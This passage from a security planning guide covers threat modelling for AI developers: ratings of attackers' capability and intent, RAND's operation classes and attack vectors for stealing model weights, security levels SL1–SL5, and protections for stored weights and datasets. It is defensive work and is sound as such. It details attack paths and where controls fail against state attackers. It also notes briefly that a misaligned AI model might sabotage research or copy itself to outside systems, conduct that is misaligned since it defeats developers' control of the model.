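| Rule | Extremist group (3, 5, 4) | Untrained individual with a grudge (1, 5, 3) | Disgruntled system administrator (4, 3, 3) | Friendly country (5, 1, 1) |
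|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Minimum | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Capability only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Intent only | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Higher of capability and targeting, but never more than intent | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The friendly country is a long-standing ally of the United States with considerable cyber capabilities. Under the maximum rule, an American agency would prepare for it as if it were a hostile military. The minimum rule can lead an agency to prepare too little. The individual with a grudge wrongly believes that a government agency is collecting slander about them. Under the minimum rule, they rate only 1 because they have no training, even though they are intelligent and could learn.

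The last rule is for defenders who expect that strong intent will raise an actor's capability and targeting. It gives the extremist group a 4, which in effect assumes that the group's capability will rise to match its targeting, and it leaves the ally at 1.

Cyber Prep doesn't prescribe a rule, but it assumes an organisation will use the same one for every adversary it considers. That is sensible because a planner who can switch rules can get almost any answer, and may well choose the one that suits the budget. It's usually better to keep the three numbers separate in the profile and combine them only when a decision needs a single figure. The minimum suits decisions that are easy to reverse, such as how often to review access logs this quarter, while the last rule is better for purchases that have to remain useful for years.

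### From ratings to likelihood

NIST's guide to risk assessment has scales for the same three factors, which it uses to help estimate likelihood. The scales probably resemble Cyber Prep's because Deborah Bodeau and Jennifer Fabius of MITRE both belonged to the working group that developed the guide. NIST defines likelihood as a weighted factor based on "a subjective analysis of the probability" that a threat is capable of exploiting a vulnerability.

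It helps to split likelihood into the chance that the actor tries and the chance that an attempt works. Intent and targeting mostly affect whether the actor tries, while capability and the defender's weaknesses mostly affect whether the attempt works. Suppose the claims company from the previous section thinks there is a 30% chance that a gang will attack its labelling supplier this year, and a 20% chance that such an attack would succeed. The likelihood of a successful attack is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%.

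The planner can't do the same calculation with ratings, such as multiplying an intent of 5 by a capability of 3, because the numbers only put actors in order. An actor rated 4 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one rated 2. *Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012) cites the security specialist Andrew Jaquith, who warns that subjective scores are still just ratings even when expressed as numbers. NIST similarly cautions that risk assessments are often "not precise instruments of measurement".

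### RAND's classes of operation

The research institute RAND rates the resources behind an attack but not its purpose. RAND (2024) consulted experts to develop five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, for a study of how to protect model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same classes to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. The figures below are rough upper limits for each class.

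| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies |
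| OC3 (insiders) | Usually far less money and expertise than other OC3 operations | Not specified | Not specified | Significant access to sensitive resources | Disgruntled employees, a senior researcher |
| OC4 | 100, with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
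| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

These classes are easier to apply than a word like "sophisticated" because they use concrete figures. Two planners who disagree about whether a gang is "moderate" can ask how many people it has and how long it could spend on one victim.

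The classes apply to operations, however, and the same actor can run operations of different classes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that OC5 covers only the few operations those states care about most. To predict which class of operation a particular state would use against it, a company has to judge how much that state wants what the company has. Applying the scale therefore depends partly on intent, even though the scale is based only on resources.

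The budgets can also be misleading. RAND gives $500,000 as an example estimate for the cost of a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser. A state that already has such a tool can use it again for much less, so a start-up could face this kind of attack even if no one would spend half a million dollars to target it. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable, well within an OC1 budget, that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

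Insiders don't fit the scale well. RAND intends each class to include the capabilities of the classes below it, but a researcher with access to the weights may have none of the hacking skill of an OC2 professional. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar investment, although some measures differ. A planner should write "OC3, insider" in the profile, since "OC3" alone would suggest a criminal syndicate.

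### Sandia's generic threat matrix

Duggan, Thomas and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear security laboratory, wrote *Categorizing Threat* (2007) to help power companies and other infrastructure owners prepare for groups whose abilities were classified. The paper provides a matrix of eight generic threat profiles, so an intelligence analyst with secret information about a group can tell a power company that it faces a "level 3" threat without naming the group. Level 1 is the most dangerous, the reverse of MITRE's and RAND's numbering.

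The matrix rates actors on commitment and resources. Commitment consists of intensity, stealth and the time an actor can devote to an attack. An actor with high intensity will accept any consequence, including death, while one with low intensity won't risk prison. Resources consist of technical staff, knowledge of computers, knowledge of physical systems, and access, meaning the ability to get someone inside a restricted system. Level 1 actors rate highest on all seven attributes, with hundreds of technical staff and years or decades to prepare, and level 8 actors rate lowest on all of them.

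Duggan and colleagues leave money out of their seven attributes and treat it as a multiplier that can raise them, because the value of currency changes and is hard to translate into ability. Funding can also lower an attribute, since a group that hires outside help becomes easier to notice. RAND's dollar figures are easier to picture, but they will need updating.

Mateski and colleagues, who also worked at Sandia, call the matrix and Cyber Prep "cousins". The matrix is quicker to use, because the analyst only has to find the closest of eight profiles. But Cyber Prep can describe actors who are strong on one factor and weak on another, such as the friendly country, which matches none of the eight profiles well.

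### Linwei Ding on all the scales

The case of Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, is a good test because his trial produced so much detail. The ratings below are judgements in hindsight, and another planner might set some of them a level higher or lower.

| Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Prep, capability | 3 | Little skill at stealing, but legitimate access that let him upload files for about a year |
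| Cyber Prep, intent | 3 | Wanted specific, valuable information and hid his outside ties |
| Cyber Prep, targeting | 4 | Kept to one organisation and a particular set of technologies |
| RAND | OC3, insider | His skill and spending alone would suggest OC1 or OC2 |
| Sandia, commitment | Medium intensity, medium stealth, months to years | Risked prison, and stayed unnoticed for a long time without covering every trace |
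| Sandia, resources | One person, medium computer knowledge, low physical knowledge, high access | Already worked inside the restricted systems |

Ding rates level 4 in Cyber Prep under the maximum rule and level 3 under the other four rules. His capability rating combines low skill and high opportunity into one number. Bodeau and colleagues give their disgruntled system administrator a 4, presumably because of the administrator's position. An administrator usually has more access than an engineer, so a 3 seems fair for Ding.

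The Sandia matrix does not fit him well. On these ratings he differs from both level 6 and level 7 on three of the seven attributes, a tie that Duggan and colleagues spaced the levels to prevent. More importantly, both levels have low access, and his access made the theft possible. The matrix has no profile for a lone insider, possibly because Duggan and colleagues drew heavily on studies of terrorist attacks and organisations.

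A planner at another company should rate the role, since the next departing engineer may be more careful than Ding. The rating will also depend partly on the company's own choices, because opportunity is the one part of an actor's capability that the defender controls. If the claims company stops the 32 people who don't need the weights from downloading them, it lowers their capability at once.

### Working out what an actor wants

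Nobody can observe intent directly, so the planner has to infer it from what actors do, what they say and what they would gain.

Past targets are often the easiest evidence to find. A group that has broken into three makers of insurance software is probably interested in insurance, so the claims company is a likely target. If the group's last three victims were a hospital, a school and a bakery, it is probably just looking for weak passwords in any industry. Mateski and colleagues also suggest asking whether deceptive emails went to chosen individuals or to everyone, since a message written for one engineer shows that the attacker researched the target.

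Another source of evidence is what the intruder took and left behind. Mateski and colleagues list questions to ask after an incident, including what type of data left the system, whether it left more than once, and whether the attackers' software was for copying data, altering it or monitoring activity. Someone who passes over open payroll files to reach the model weights is unlikely to be an ordinary extortionist. What happens to the data afterwards is also evidence. Whoever leaked Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 put it on public platforms, which a thief hoping to sell it wouldn't do. But an intruder may leave the weights alone because they couldn't find them, so untouched files are weaker evidence than stolen ones.

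The planner can also ask who could benefit from a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights are useful immediately, while a stolen training technique is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A criminal gang that takes a description of a training method therefore probably means to sell it. This reasoning narrows the possible motives, but it can't identify a culprit, because many people would gain from almost any theft.

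Finally, actors sometimes announce what they want. Governments publish plans for their AI industries, activists publish demands and criminals claim responsibility for attacks. A national plan is good evidence that a state wants better models, but weak evidence that it wants them from a particular start-up. Claims of responsibility need the same caution as Lapsus$'s claims about Mercor.

Different kinds of evidence that agree are more convincing than a lot of evidence of one kind. In Ding's case, the files he took, the company he was founding and that company's document all point to a competing business. Whether he also meant to benefit the Chinese state is still in dispute, but a company in Google's position would have needed much the same protections either way. Planners can often be fairly sure what an actor wants to do with a component even when they can't tell on whose behalf.

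### Two readings of a detected intrusion

When an organisation finds an intruder, it has to decide whether it has seen the whole attack. Bodeau and colleagues contrast two ways of making that decision.

After an intrusion, some organisations infer the intruder's goal from what they saw and a few obvious next steps. If the intruder copied files, they assume it wanted those files and perhaps others like them. They also judge its capability by the techniques it used. Other organisations treat the incident as preparation for something larger. They assume the intruder is holding back its best techniques, so they rate its capability above anything they have seen. The higher levels of preparedness in Cyber Prep are based on this second view.

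A company that reads an incident narrowly may reset a few passwords and miss that the intruder can still alter its training data. A broad reading is hard to disprove, because a defender who believes the intruder has hidden techniques can treat even crude tools as a disguise. Before raising the rating, a planner should look for evidence of preparation, such as new accounts, maps of the network or software left running.

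Simple arithmetic can help a planner weigh such a sign. Suppose an intruder copied the claims company's labelling instructions and created a spare account but never used it. Before considering the account, the planner puts the chance that the intruder wanted only the instructions at 70% and the chance that it was preparing for more at 30%. An intruder who wanted only the instructions would leave a spare account perhaps 10% of the time, and one preparing for more would do so perhaps 60% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the first possibility and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the second. The chance that the intruder was preparing for more rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.07 + 0.18), or 72%.

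Every number in this calculation is a guess. Writing them down lets a colleague who thinks spare accounts are common among ordinary thieves change the 10% to 40% and see that the answer falls to 39%.

### Whether to plan for capability alone

Some defenders would assess only what an actor could do and prepare for that. They might argue that intent is hidden and can change overnight with an election, a lost contract or a quarrel, whereas skilled staff and infrastructure take years to build.

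Duggan and colleagues come closest to this position. They leave motivations and goals out of their matrix because they think existing methods focus on subjective political and social motives and keep defenders chasing the "threat of the day". They still consider the actor's will in part, through intensity, which measures how much the actor would risk. Mateski and colleagues add that labels such as "hacktivist" encourage preconceived ideas about motive. Even Bodeau and colleagues, who rate intent, concede that organisations generally lack current, well-founded intelligence and know at best what they or their peers have seen.

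The main problem with planning for capability alone is that a defender can't work out from it which component to guard. Two OC4 operations might have the same staff and budget, but one might aim to copy a model's weights and the other to poison its training data. Sandia's matrix was for owners of critical infrastructure, who could often assume that an attacker wanted to disrupt their service, but the owner of an AI system can't make such a simple assumption about what an attacker wants.

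Capability is also harder to see, and can change faster, than the argument suggests. RAND warns that anyone who judges from detected attacks will systematically underestimate advanced ones, because defenders never discover or never disclose many of them. A state may need years to train hackers, but an extortion gang can buy access to a company in an afternoon, and an engineer can gain it through a promotion.

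A profile can include an actor's intent even when it's uncertain, by listing several possible intents with a probability for each. Sherman's image recognition start-up might give a military hacking unit a 60% chance of wanting to copy the weights, 40% of wanting to learn how to fool the model and 5% of wanting to destroy it. The figures add up to more than 100% because the unit may want several things at once. If the unit's government then buys a similar model elsewhere, the start-up can lower the first figure and keep the rest of the profile.

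The case for planning around capability is still strong in some situations, such as protecting shared systems. An attacker who takes over the staff login system can steal, alter or delete almost anything, so the defender gains little by guessing which they intend. Bodeau and colleagues recommend preparing shared resources for the worst adversary that any part of the organisation faces, and letting each part plan for its own adversaries beyond that.

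When protection takes a long time to build, it would be foolish to wait for proof of hostile intent before starting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may eventually need to withstand the strongest states to start planning secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now, because the work could take years. An actor's intentions could change several times before the work is finished, while its capability is unlikely to shrink much.

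The argument also holds when the planner has no real evidence about intent. A small research group that has never had an incident and has no contacts in the security field should write "unknown" under intent, because any probabilities it entered would be meaningless. It should estimate which class of operation could reach its data and spend its effort on baseline controls until it learns more.

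## Matching an actor's capability to the systems it could break into

Attackers rarely start with direct access to the model weights or training data they want. They break into something easier first, such as a contractor's account or an engineer's laptop, and move from there to the target. The chain of systems and people they pass through is called the attack path. In the third step, the planner maps the attack paths to each component and works out which ones a particular actor could follow.

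Sherman's image recognition start-up is a good example because its weights are its main asset and it depends on many vendors and contractors. Sherman doesn't describe the start-up's systems, so the details below are hypothetical.

### Drawing the path backwards

The planner starts with the component and asks what can read it. At the start-up, the weights are in a storage account at a cloud provider. The training cluster (the group of linked machines that trains the model) can read them, and four engineers can log in to the cluster. Next the planner asks what can reach each of those. The engineers' laptops connect through an office router, a contractor maintains the training software, and a data supplier uploads labelled pictures to a folder that the cluster reads. The planner stops at anything a stranger could reach, such as an email inbox or the office door.

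Working backwards from the weights keeps the map small because it leaves out systems that don't lead to them. It also tends to turn up forgotten copies.

| Place | How it leads to the weights | Weakness | Where to cut the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Holds the file | An old copy sits in a test folder with weaker login rules | Delete the copy |
| Training cluster | Reads and writes the weights | Any engineer's program can copy the whole file | Let programs use the weights without copying them |
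| Staff devices | Engineers log in to the cluster from them | Engineers read email on the same laptops | Give them separate machines for cluster work |
| Network equipment | Carries traffic between the office and the cloud | The router's maker no longer updates it | Replace the router |
| Cloud provider | Its administrators run the storage | The start-up doesn't know which of them could read the file | Keep the decryption keys elsewhere |
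| Data supplier | Uploads pictures to the cluster's folder | The supplier's login also opens other folders | Limit the login to one folder |

The planner checks whether the actor could exploit the weakness at each place. An amateur could probably use a known flaw in the old router. Reaching the weights through the cloud provider's administrators would take much more capability, so this weakness matters only if the register includes an actor who could do it.

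An attacker needs only one route to work but has to get through every step of it. Suppose there are three separate routes into the start-up's cluster, each with two steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting through each step. Each route works 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.64³, or about 74%. If the attacker then has a 60% chance of copying the weights out, the overall chance of theft is about 44%.

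Closing one of the three routes lowers that to about 35%. Leaving all three open but cutting the chance of the final copy from 60% to 10% lowers it to about 7%. The calculation treats the steps as independent, which would be wrong if one administrator's password opened several of them. But it shows why a planner should look first for a step that all the routes share, which is often close to the component.

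### RAND's 38 attack vectors

The 60% in that example is invented. A planner can get a better first estimate from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study that introduced the OC1 to OC5 classes. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real attacks, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts reported non-public cases.

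RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each vector. Each point on the scale covers 20 percentage points, so a 1 means a chance of up to 20% and a 5 means more than 80%. RAND then showed the experts its draft scores, took corrections and held workshops where they could debate with each other. The final scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors.

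The table gives the highest score that any vector in each category received, since an attacker can choose the easiest.

| Category | Examples | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using flaws in software | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | Tricking staff, finding exposed passwords | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | Flaws in the software that checks logins | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
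| Bypassing the main security system | Wrong settings, forgotten copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine learning software, distillation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Unauthorised physical access | Planted devices, break-ins | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Supply chain attacks | Outside software, services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
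| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

OC3 already scores high in six of the nine categories, but some of the differences between classes are visible only in the individual vectors. For example, bribery scores 4 for both OC3 and OC4, while getting a spy hired scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC3 and higher for OC4, and a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have thought about those eight. One vector, a military takeover of the site, scores above 1 only for OC5.

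These scores are expert estimates from 2024, and RAND marks seven vectors, including all five AI-specific ones, as liable to change very rapidly. (The section on revising the plan covers AI's effect on attackers' capability.) The experts mostly agreed about ordinary computer attacks and about OC1 to OC3. Their answers varied much more on physical, human and supply chain attacks, and on what OC4 and OC5 operations can do. The scores are therefore least reliable for OC4 and OC5, which are also the attackers a company has most trouble judging for itself.

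The scores are also easy to misread. RAND assumed the victim was an average technology company with only commonly available protections, so a well-defended company should expect lower figures. It counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other defences remained. Each score already accounts for the attacker's willingness to try and its ability to carry out any other attacks needed first, so multiplying the scores along a path, as in the arithmetic above, would count some of those difficulties twice.

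RAND based each OC3 score on whichever actor in the class would be best at that vector, so no single OC3 actor necessarily has every ability in the column. For example, a criminal syndicate may be good at finding software flaws, while a disgruntled employee may already have a login.

An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed. If one attempt has a 15% chance of success, there is an 80% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed. RAND says that many attempts raise the overall likelihood in this way, so a planner should consider how many groups of a given class might be interested, as well as how capable each one is.

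RAND limited the list to the theft of weights. A planner worried about poisoning can use its account of how attackers get into a network, but not its account of what they do once inside. An attacker who plants bad examples on public web pages doesn't need to enter the network.

### What separates SL1 from SL5

RAND also describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attackers of the operational capacity (OC) with the same number. It assigned each protective measure to the lowest level where the matching attackers scored above 1 for the attack that the measure addresses, then adjusted the results with the experts. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, and programmes to detect disloyal staff first appear at SL3.

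| Level | Meant to withstand | Measures that set it apart | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access limited to what each job needs, a commercial cloud provider's data centres | No set number |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws | No set number |
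| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, approval by several people for sensitive actions, an insider threat programme | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage, hardware that limits output, confidential computing, vetting of investors | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source | Eight |

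The levels are cumulative, so an organisation at SL4 also needs everything from SL1 to SL3. Confidential computing uses special hardware to shield data from the rest of the machine during computation. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next big improvement for securing weights, but in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use.

The approach changes as the levels rise. SL2 mostly means applying ordinary security measures everywhere. It doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, the defender assumes that someone hostile already has a login or knows of a flaw the defender hasn't found, and limits what that person could reach. At SL4, the defender no longer relies on software or ordinary hardware to protect the most critical points. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that anyone who tried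 would probably need help from national security agencies.

A high level in one category doesn't make up for a low one in another. A company with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen if it has forgotten about a copy on an old server. A company can therefore use the benchmarks as a checklist for gaps, even if it doesn't intend to reach the next level.

The security levels are less useful as proof of safety, because they rest on informed opinion that nobody has confirmed by experiment. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At higher levels, some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, and others said such a cut was unnecessary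 or unworkable. A planner who cites SL4 as the answer to an intelligence service is relying on these opinions, which may be the best evidence there is.

### Know-how as a target

Someone who wants to catch up with a rival may only need to steal its algorithms, not its weights. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A technique that puts its owner a year ahead could therefore cut a thief's computing bill by roughly two-thirds.

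Obtaining a technique differs from obtaining a file, because the weights of a leading model may take up terabytes, while an engineer can explain a training method over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for obtaining such techniques, again in nine categories. The people they consulted rated human intelligence threats, and other risks that don't involve hacking, as highly feasible for every class from OC1 to OC5. But in the 2024 study, bribery and the other ways of getting weights through people all scored 1 for OC1 and OC2. This difference makes sense, because an amateur would struggle to recruit an engineer to smuggle out a model but could easily listen to a careless conference talk.

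The same study sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, or limiting how many people know a whole method and how many places hold it. The limits become stricter from ISL2 upwards. ISL3 adds formal data classification and an insider threat programme, and ISL4 and ISL5 also restrict researchers' travel and communication.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that an organisation protecting its techniques also needs suitable security for its weights, partly because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. But the two security levels can differ. An organisation might aim for SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its techniques if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. It should base that decision on the targeting intent in the register.

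### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into something a company could build. The first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), has 43 controls in ten families and builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls. The draft covers only work that takes years, such as secure buildings, new chip designs and staff vetting. The task force wants leading AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

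The draft lists more critical assets than RAND's 2024 study did, including research, inputs that an attacker could poison and outputs that a rival could use for distillation. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model as an insider threat, since it might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems, but this version has no measures aimed specifically at that threat.

Its design for protecting weights blocks attacks at a step they share, close to the weights themselves. The developer's entire secure network has no outside connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where systems can use the weights directly. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only approved code, and a physical limit on outgoing data would make stealing the weights take too long to be practical. Staff in the secure areas must always work in pairs.

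Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough against a hostile state without government help. They also don't know whether links between distant sites can ever be secure enough. If not, developers may have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The limit on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the legitimate outputs that have to leave the enclave, so a company with a small model, like the start-up, could not rely on it.

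Nevo co-wrote both RAND studies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he proposes a US national programme to close gaps in hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings.

### What developers and the law promise

A customer or partner whose data an AI developer holds will want to know which security level that developer has reached. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading AI developers does not reach SL5, the top level, and on the present course developers will probably automate AI research before reaching it. The group exists to promote SL5, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but its view is consistent with RAND's.

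Lower levels are harder to judge from outside. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and identifies model weight security as one of their shared components. These policies are the companies' own commitments, so a planner should treat a developer's statement that it protects its weights like any other claim in the register, and ask who tested the protections and against what class of attacker.

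American law now partly ties security to the attacker. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework will cover weights, training data, source code and methods, and the department must write the framework's requirements into the rules for contractors.

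Section 1513's general rule is that security should be proportional to the harm if someone stole or tampered with the technology, whereas RAND sets requirements by type of attacker. The framework must put the most capable AI systems first because attackers may want those most, and the department must judge that interest from threat reports and its own risk assessments. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. Congress also tells the Secretary to weigh the benefits against the downside of slowing AI development. But Congress doesn't name classes of attacker or say how capable an attacker the contractor must withstand, so a contractor that needs a specific threat to plan against will have to wait for the department's framework or choose one itself.

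### Suppliers as part of the path

The Mercor breach began in a security scanner and reached Mercor through an outside software library, so a customer whose map of attack paths went back only as far as Mercor would have missed the first two steps.

RAND's experts gave OC3 actors a 4 for attacks through outside services, equipment and code, but only a 2 for attacks through vendors that hold an organisation's information. The Mercor breach was the first kind of attack for Mercor and the second kind for its customers. A planner protecting training data should probably rate attacks through such vendors higher than 2, though one case can't show that RAND's score is too low, especially as RAND was scoring routes to weights and Mercor handled training data.

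Thiergart and colleagues ask organisations to keep an inventory of suppliers that records what each one provides and how critical it is. They also want contracts to pass the same security requirements down to subcontractors, with checks on suppliers several steps removed. A decent start for the start-up would be to ask what each supplier can read, what it can change and who could force it to cooperate, as the answers differ a lot between suppliers.

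A cloud provider may be able to read a great deal of data, but it may also be the most secure part of the system. RAND notes that organisations gain various protections just by using a modern platform. But the provider's staff then become possible routes to the data, as does any government with legal power over the provider. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against organisations within their borders.

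A data supplier may never see the weights, but it sends files that the training cluster will read. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a physically separate area until it passes screening. They admit that even the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

Few companies can block an attack path that goes through a chip maker. Security features have to be built in before a chip's design is final, so a buyer can't add them later, and according to Thiergart and colleagues, the makers' own threat models for confidential computing leave out physical attacks. The start-up has little influence over chip design, but it can record the weakness and make sure the machines are kept somewhere with good locks.

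### One path, two attackers

Suppose a competitor hires an espionage firm, an OC3 actor, to steal the start-up's weights. The firm plans to break into the contractor that maintains the training software, use that access to get onto an engineer's laptop, move from there to the cluster, and copy the weights out.

An engineer at the start-up starts testing the contractor's updates before anyone installs them. Staff log in with hardware keys, so a stolen password is no longer enough to get in. Programs on the cluster can use the weights only through an interface that doesn't return the whole file, and two people have to approve any export. The start-up also deletes the old copy in the test folder.

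These controls would probably stop the firm, or at least make it look for an easier way to earn its fee. An engineer it bribes still can't export the weights alone. The start-up has not reached SL3, which requires much more, but it has put SL3-style controls on the attack path that worries it most.

Now suppose the attacker is the military hacking unit that the start-up already suspects is interested, and that it mounts an OC4 operation. The unit wants the same file and can try the same path. The table gives RAND's scores for the vector in brackets.

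| Step | Control that probably stops the firm | OC3 score | OC4 score | Why it may not stop the unit | What RAND adds at SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's software | Engineer tests each update | 4 | 5 (outside code) | The unit can hide a change well enough to pass an ordinary test | A strict list of permitted software |
| Engineer's laptop | Hardware login key | 2 | 4 (a large stock of undiscovered flaws) | The unit can take over the laptop after the engineer logs in | Simplified devices that offer fewer ways in |
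| Training cluster | Interface that won't release the whole file | 2 | 3 (flaws in access control code) | The interface is software, and the unit may find a flaw in it | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| Export | Approval by two people | 1 | 3 (getting a spy hired) | One approver may work for the unit, which then has to deceive or pressure only one more | A stronger insider threat programme, with occasional integrity tests |

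The unit can also use methods that were barely available to the firm. Getting past physical access controls scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so the start-up has to take the security of the provider's building more seriously. The score for eavesdropping rises from 2 to 4.

Deleting the spare copy of its sensitive data protects the start-up about as well against the unit as against the firm. Finding the copy scores 3 for OC3 and 5 for OC4, but no attacker can find it once it has been deleted. Limiting the data supplier's login to one folder helps in a similar way, because a spy who steals the login gets very little with it. Controls that remove something from the attack path tend to last longer than barriers, which a stronger attacker can often get past. RAND makes the same point about SL3, quoting the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface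 is the vulnerability".

The start-up almost certainly can't afford SL4. RAND expects an SL4 organisation to have four independent layers of security and staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies, and to accept real losses in convenience and productivity. With no revenue yet, the start-up would do better to remove everything it can from the path, move the weights to a provider that already defends itself against states, and accept that part of the path will stay open.

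For each control, the planner should record the strongest class of attacker it is expected to stop, so that the entry for the laptops reads "hardware keys: OC3, not OC4". An entry that said only "hardware keys installed" would look just as good to the executives, who might not learn about this limit until an OC4 attacker had the weights.

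## Protecting stored weights and datasets from theft

Even careful mapping usually leaves some attack path open. So in the fourth step, the planner assumes that a thief will reach the weights or the dataset, and chooses protections for the file itself based on what the thief would do with it.

### Four reasons to steal a file

A thief who wants to run a model needs its architecture and nearly all of its weights. A tenth of the weights is almost useless, because the model's answers depend on all of its layers. Stealing enough of a large model's weights to run it can take days.

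A thief who wants to sell or publish data benefits from stealing any part of it. A gang that copies 5,000 of the claims company's files can threaten to publish them, even if an alarm stops the gang from copying the rest.

Someone who wants to study a model may need only the architecture or a fragment. An attacker who hopes to fool the start-up's image recognition model could learn a lot from its test results, which show the pictures it gets wrong.

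Someone who wants to expose a particular person needs only that person's records, which might fit on one page. Almost no barrier can reliably stop a patient thief from taking so little data, so the safest course is not to hold those records.

| Purpose | What the thief needs | What helps most | What helps little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | The architecture and nearly all the weights | Limits on outbound data, approval by two people for any copy, isolated keys | De-identification |
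| Sell or publish data | Any sizeable part of the dataset | Separate storage areas, few people with access, offline storage of old data | Limits on outbound data |
| Study the model | The architecture, some weights or the test results | Strict access to design documents and test data as well as weights | Limits on outbound data |
| Expose people | Their records | Deletion, de-identification | Limits on outbound data, decoys |

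The table omits encryption because it is a baseline control for every row. It also omits rivals who only want a model that behaves similarly, since they can distill one through the API without stealing a file.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, warns in *Development-time threats* that a stolen model may disclose some of its training data. A rival who steals the claims company's weights to run the model could therefore also obtain claimants' details, so the company should remove those details before training if it can.

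### Encryption and the people who can read the file anyway

NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, covers stored data under control SC-28 and data in transit under SC-8. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting model weights in both states and keeping them on secure servers rather than local devices.

Encryption at rest prevents a thief from reading data if they get the storage without the key, for example by stealing a disk or buying a discarded server. It may not help if someone makes a cloud folder public by mistake, because some storage services automatically decrypt files for anyone the access settings allow.

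Encryption in transit prevents someone who taps the connection between the claims company and its labelling supplier from reading the files. The files are decrypted at each end, so a thief who controls the supplier's computers can read them there.

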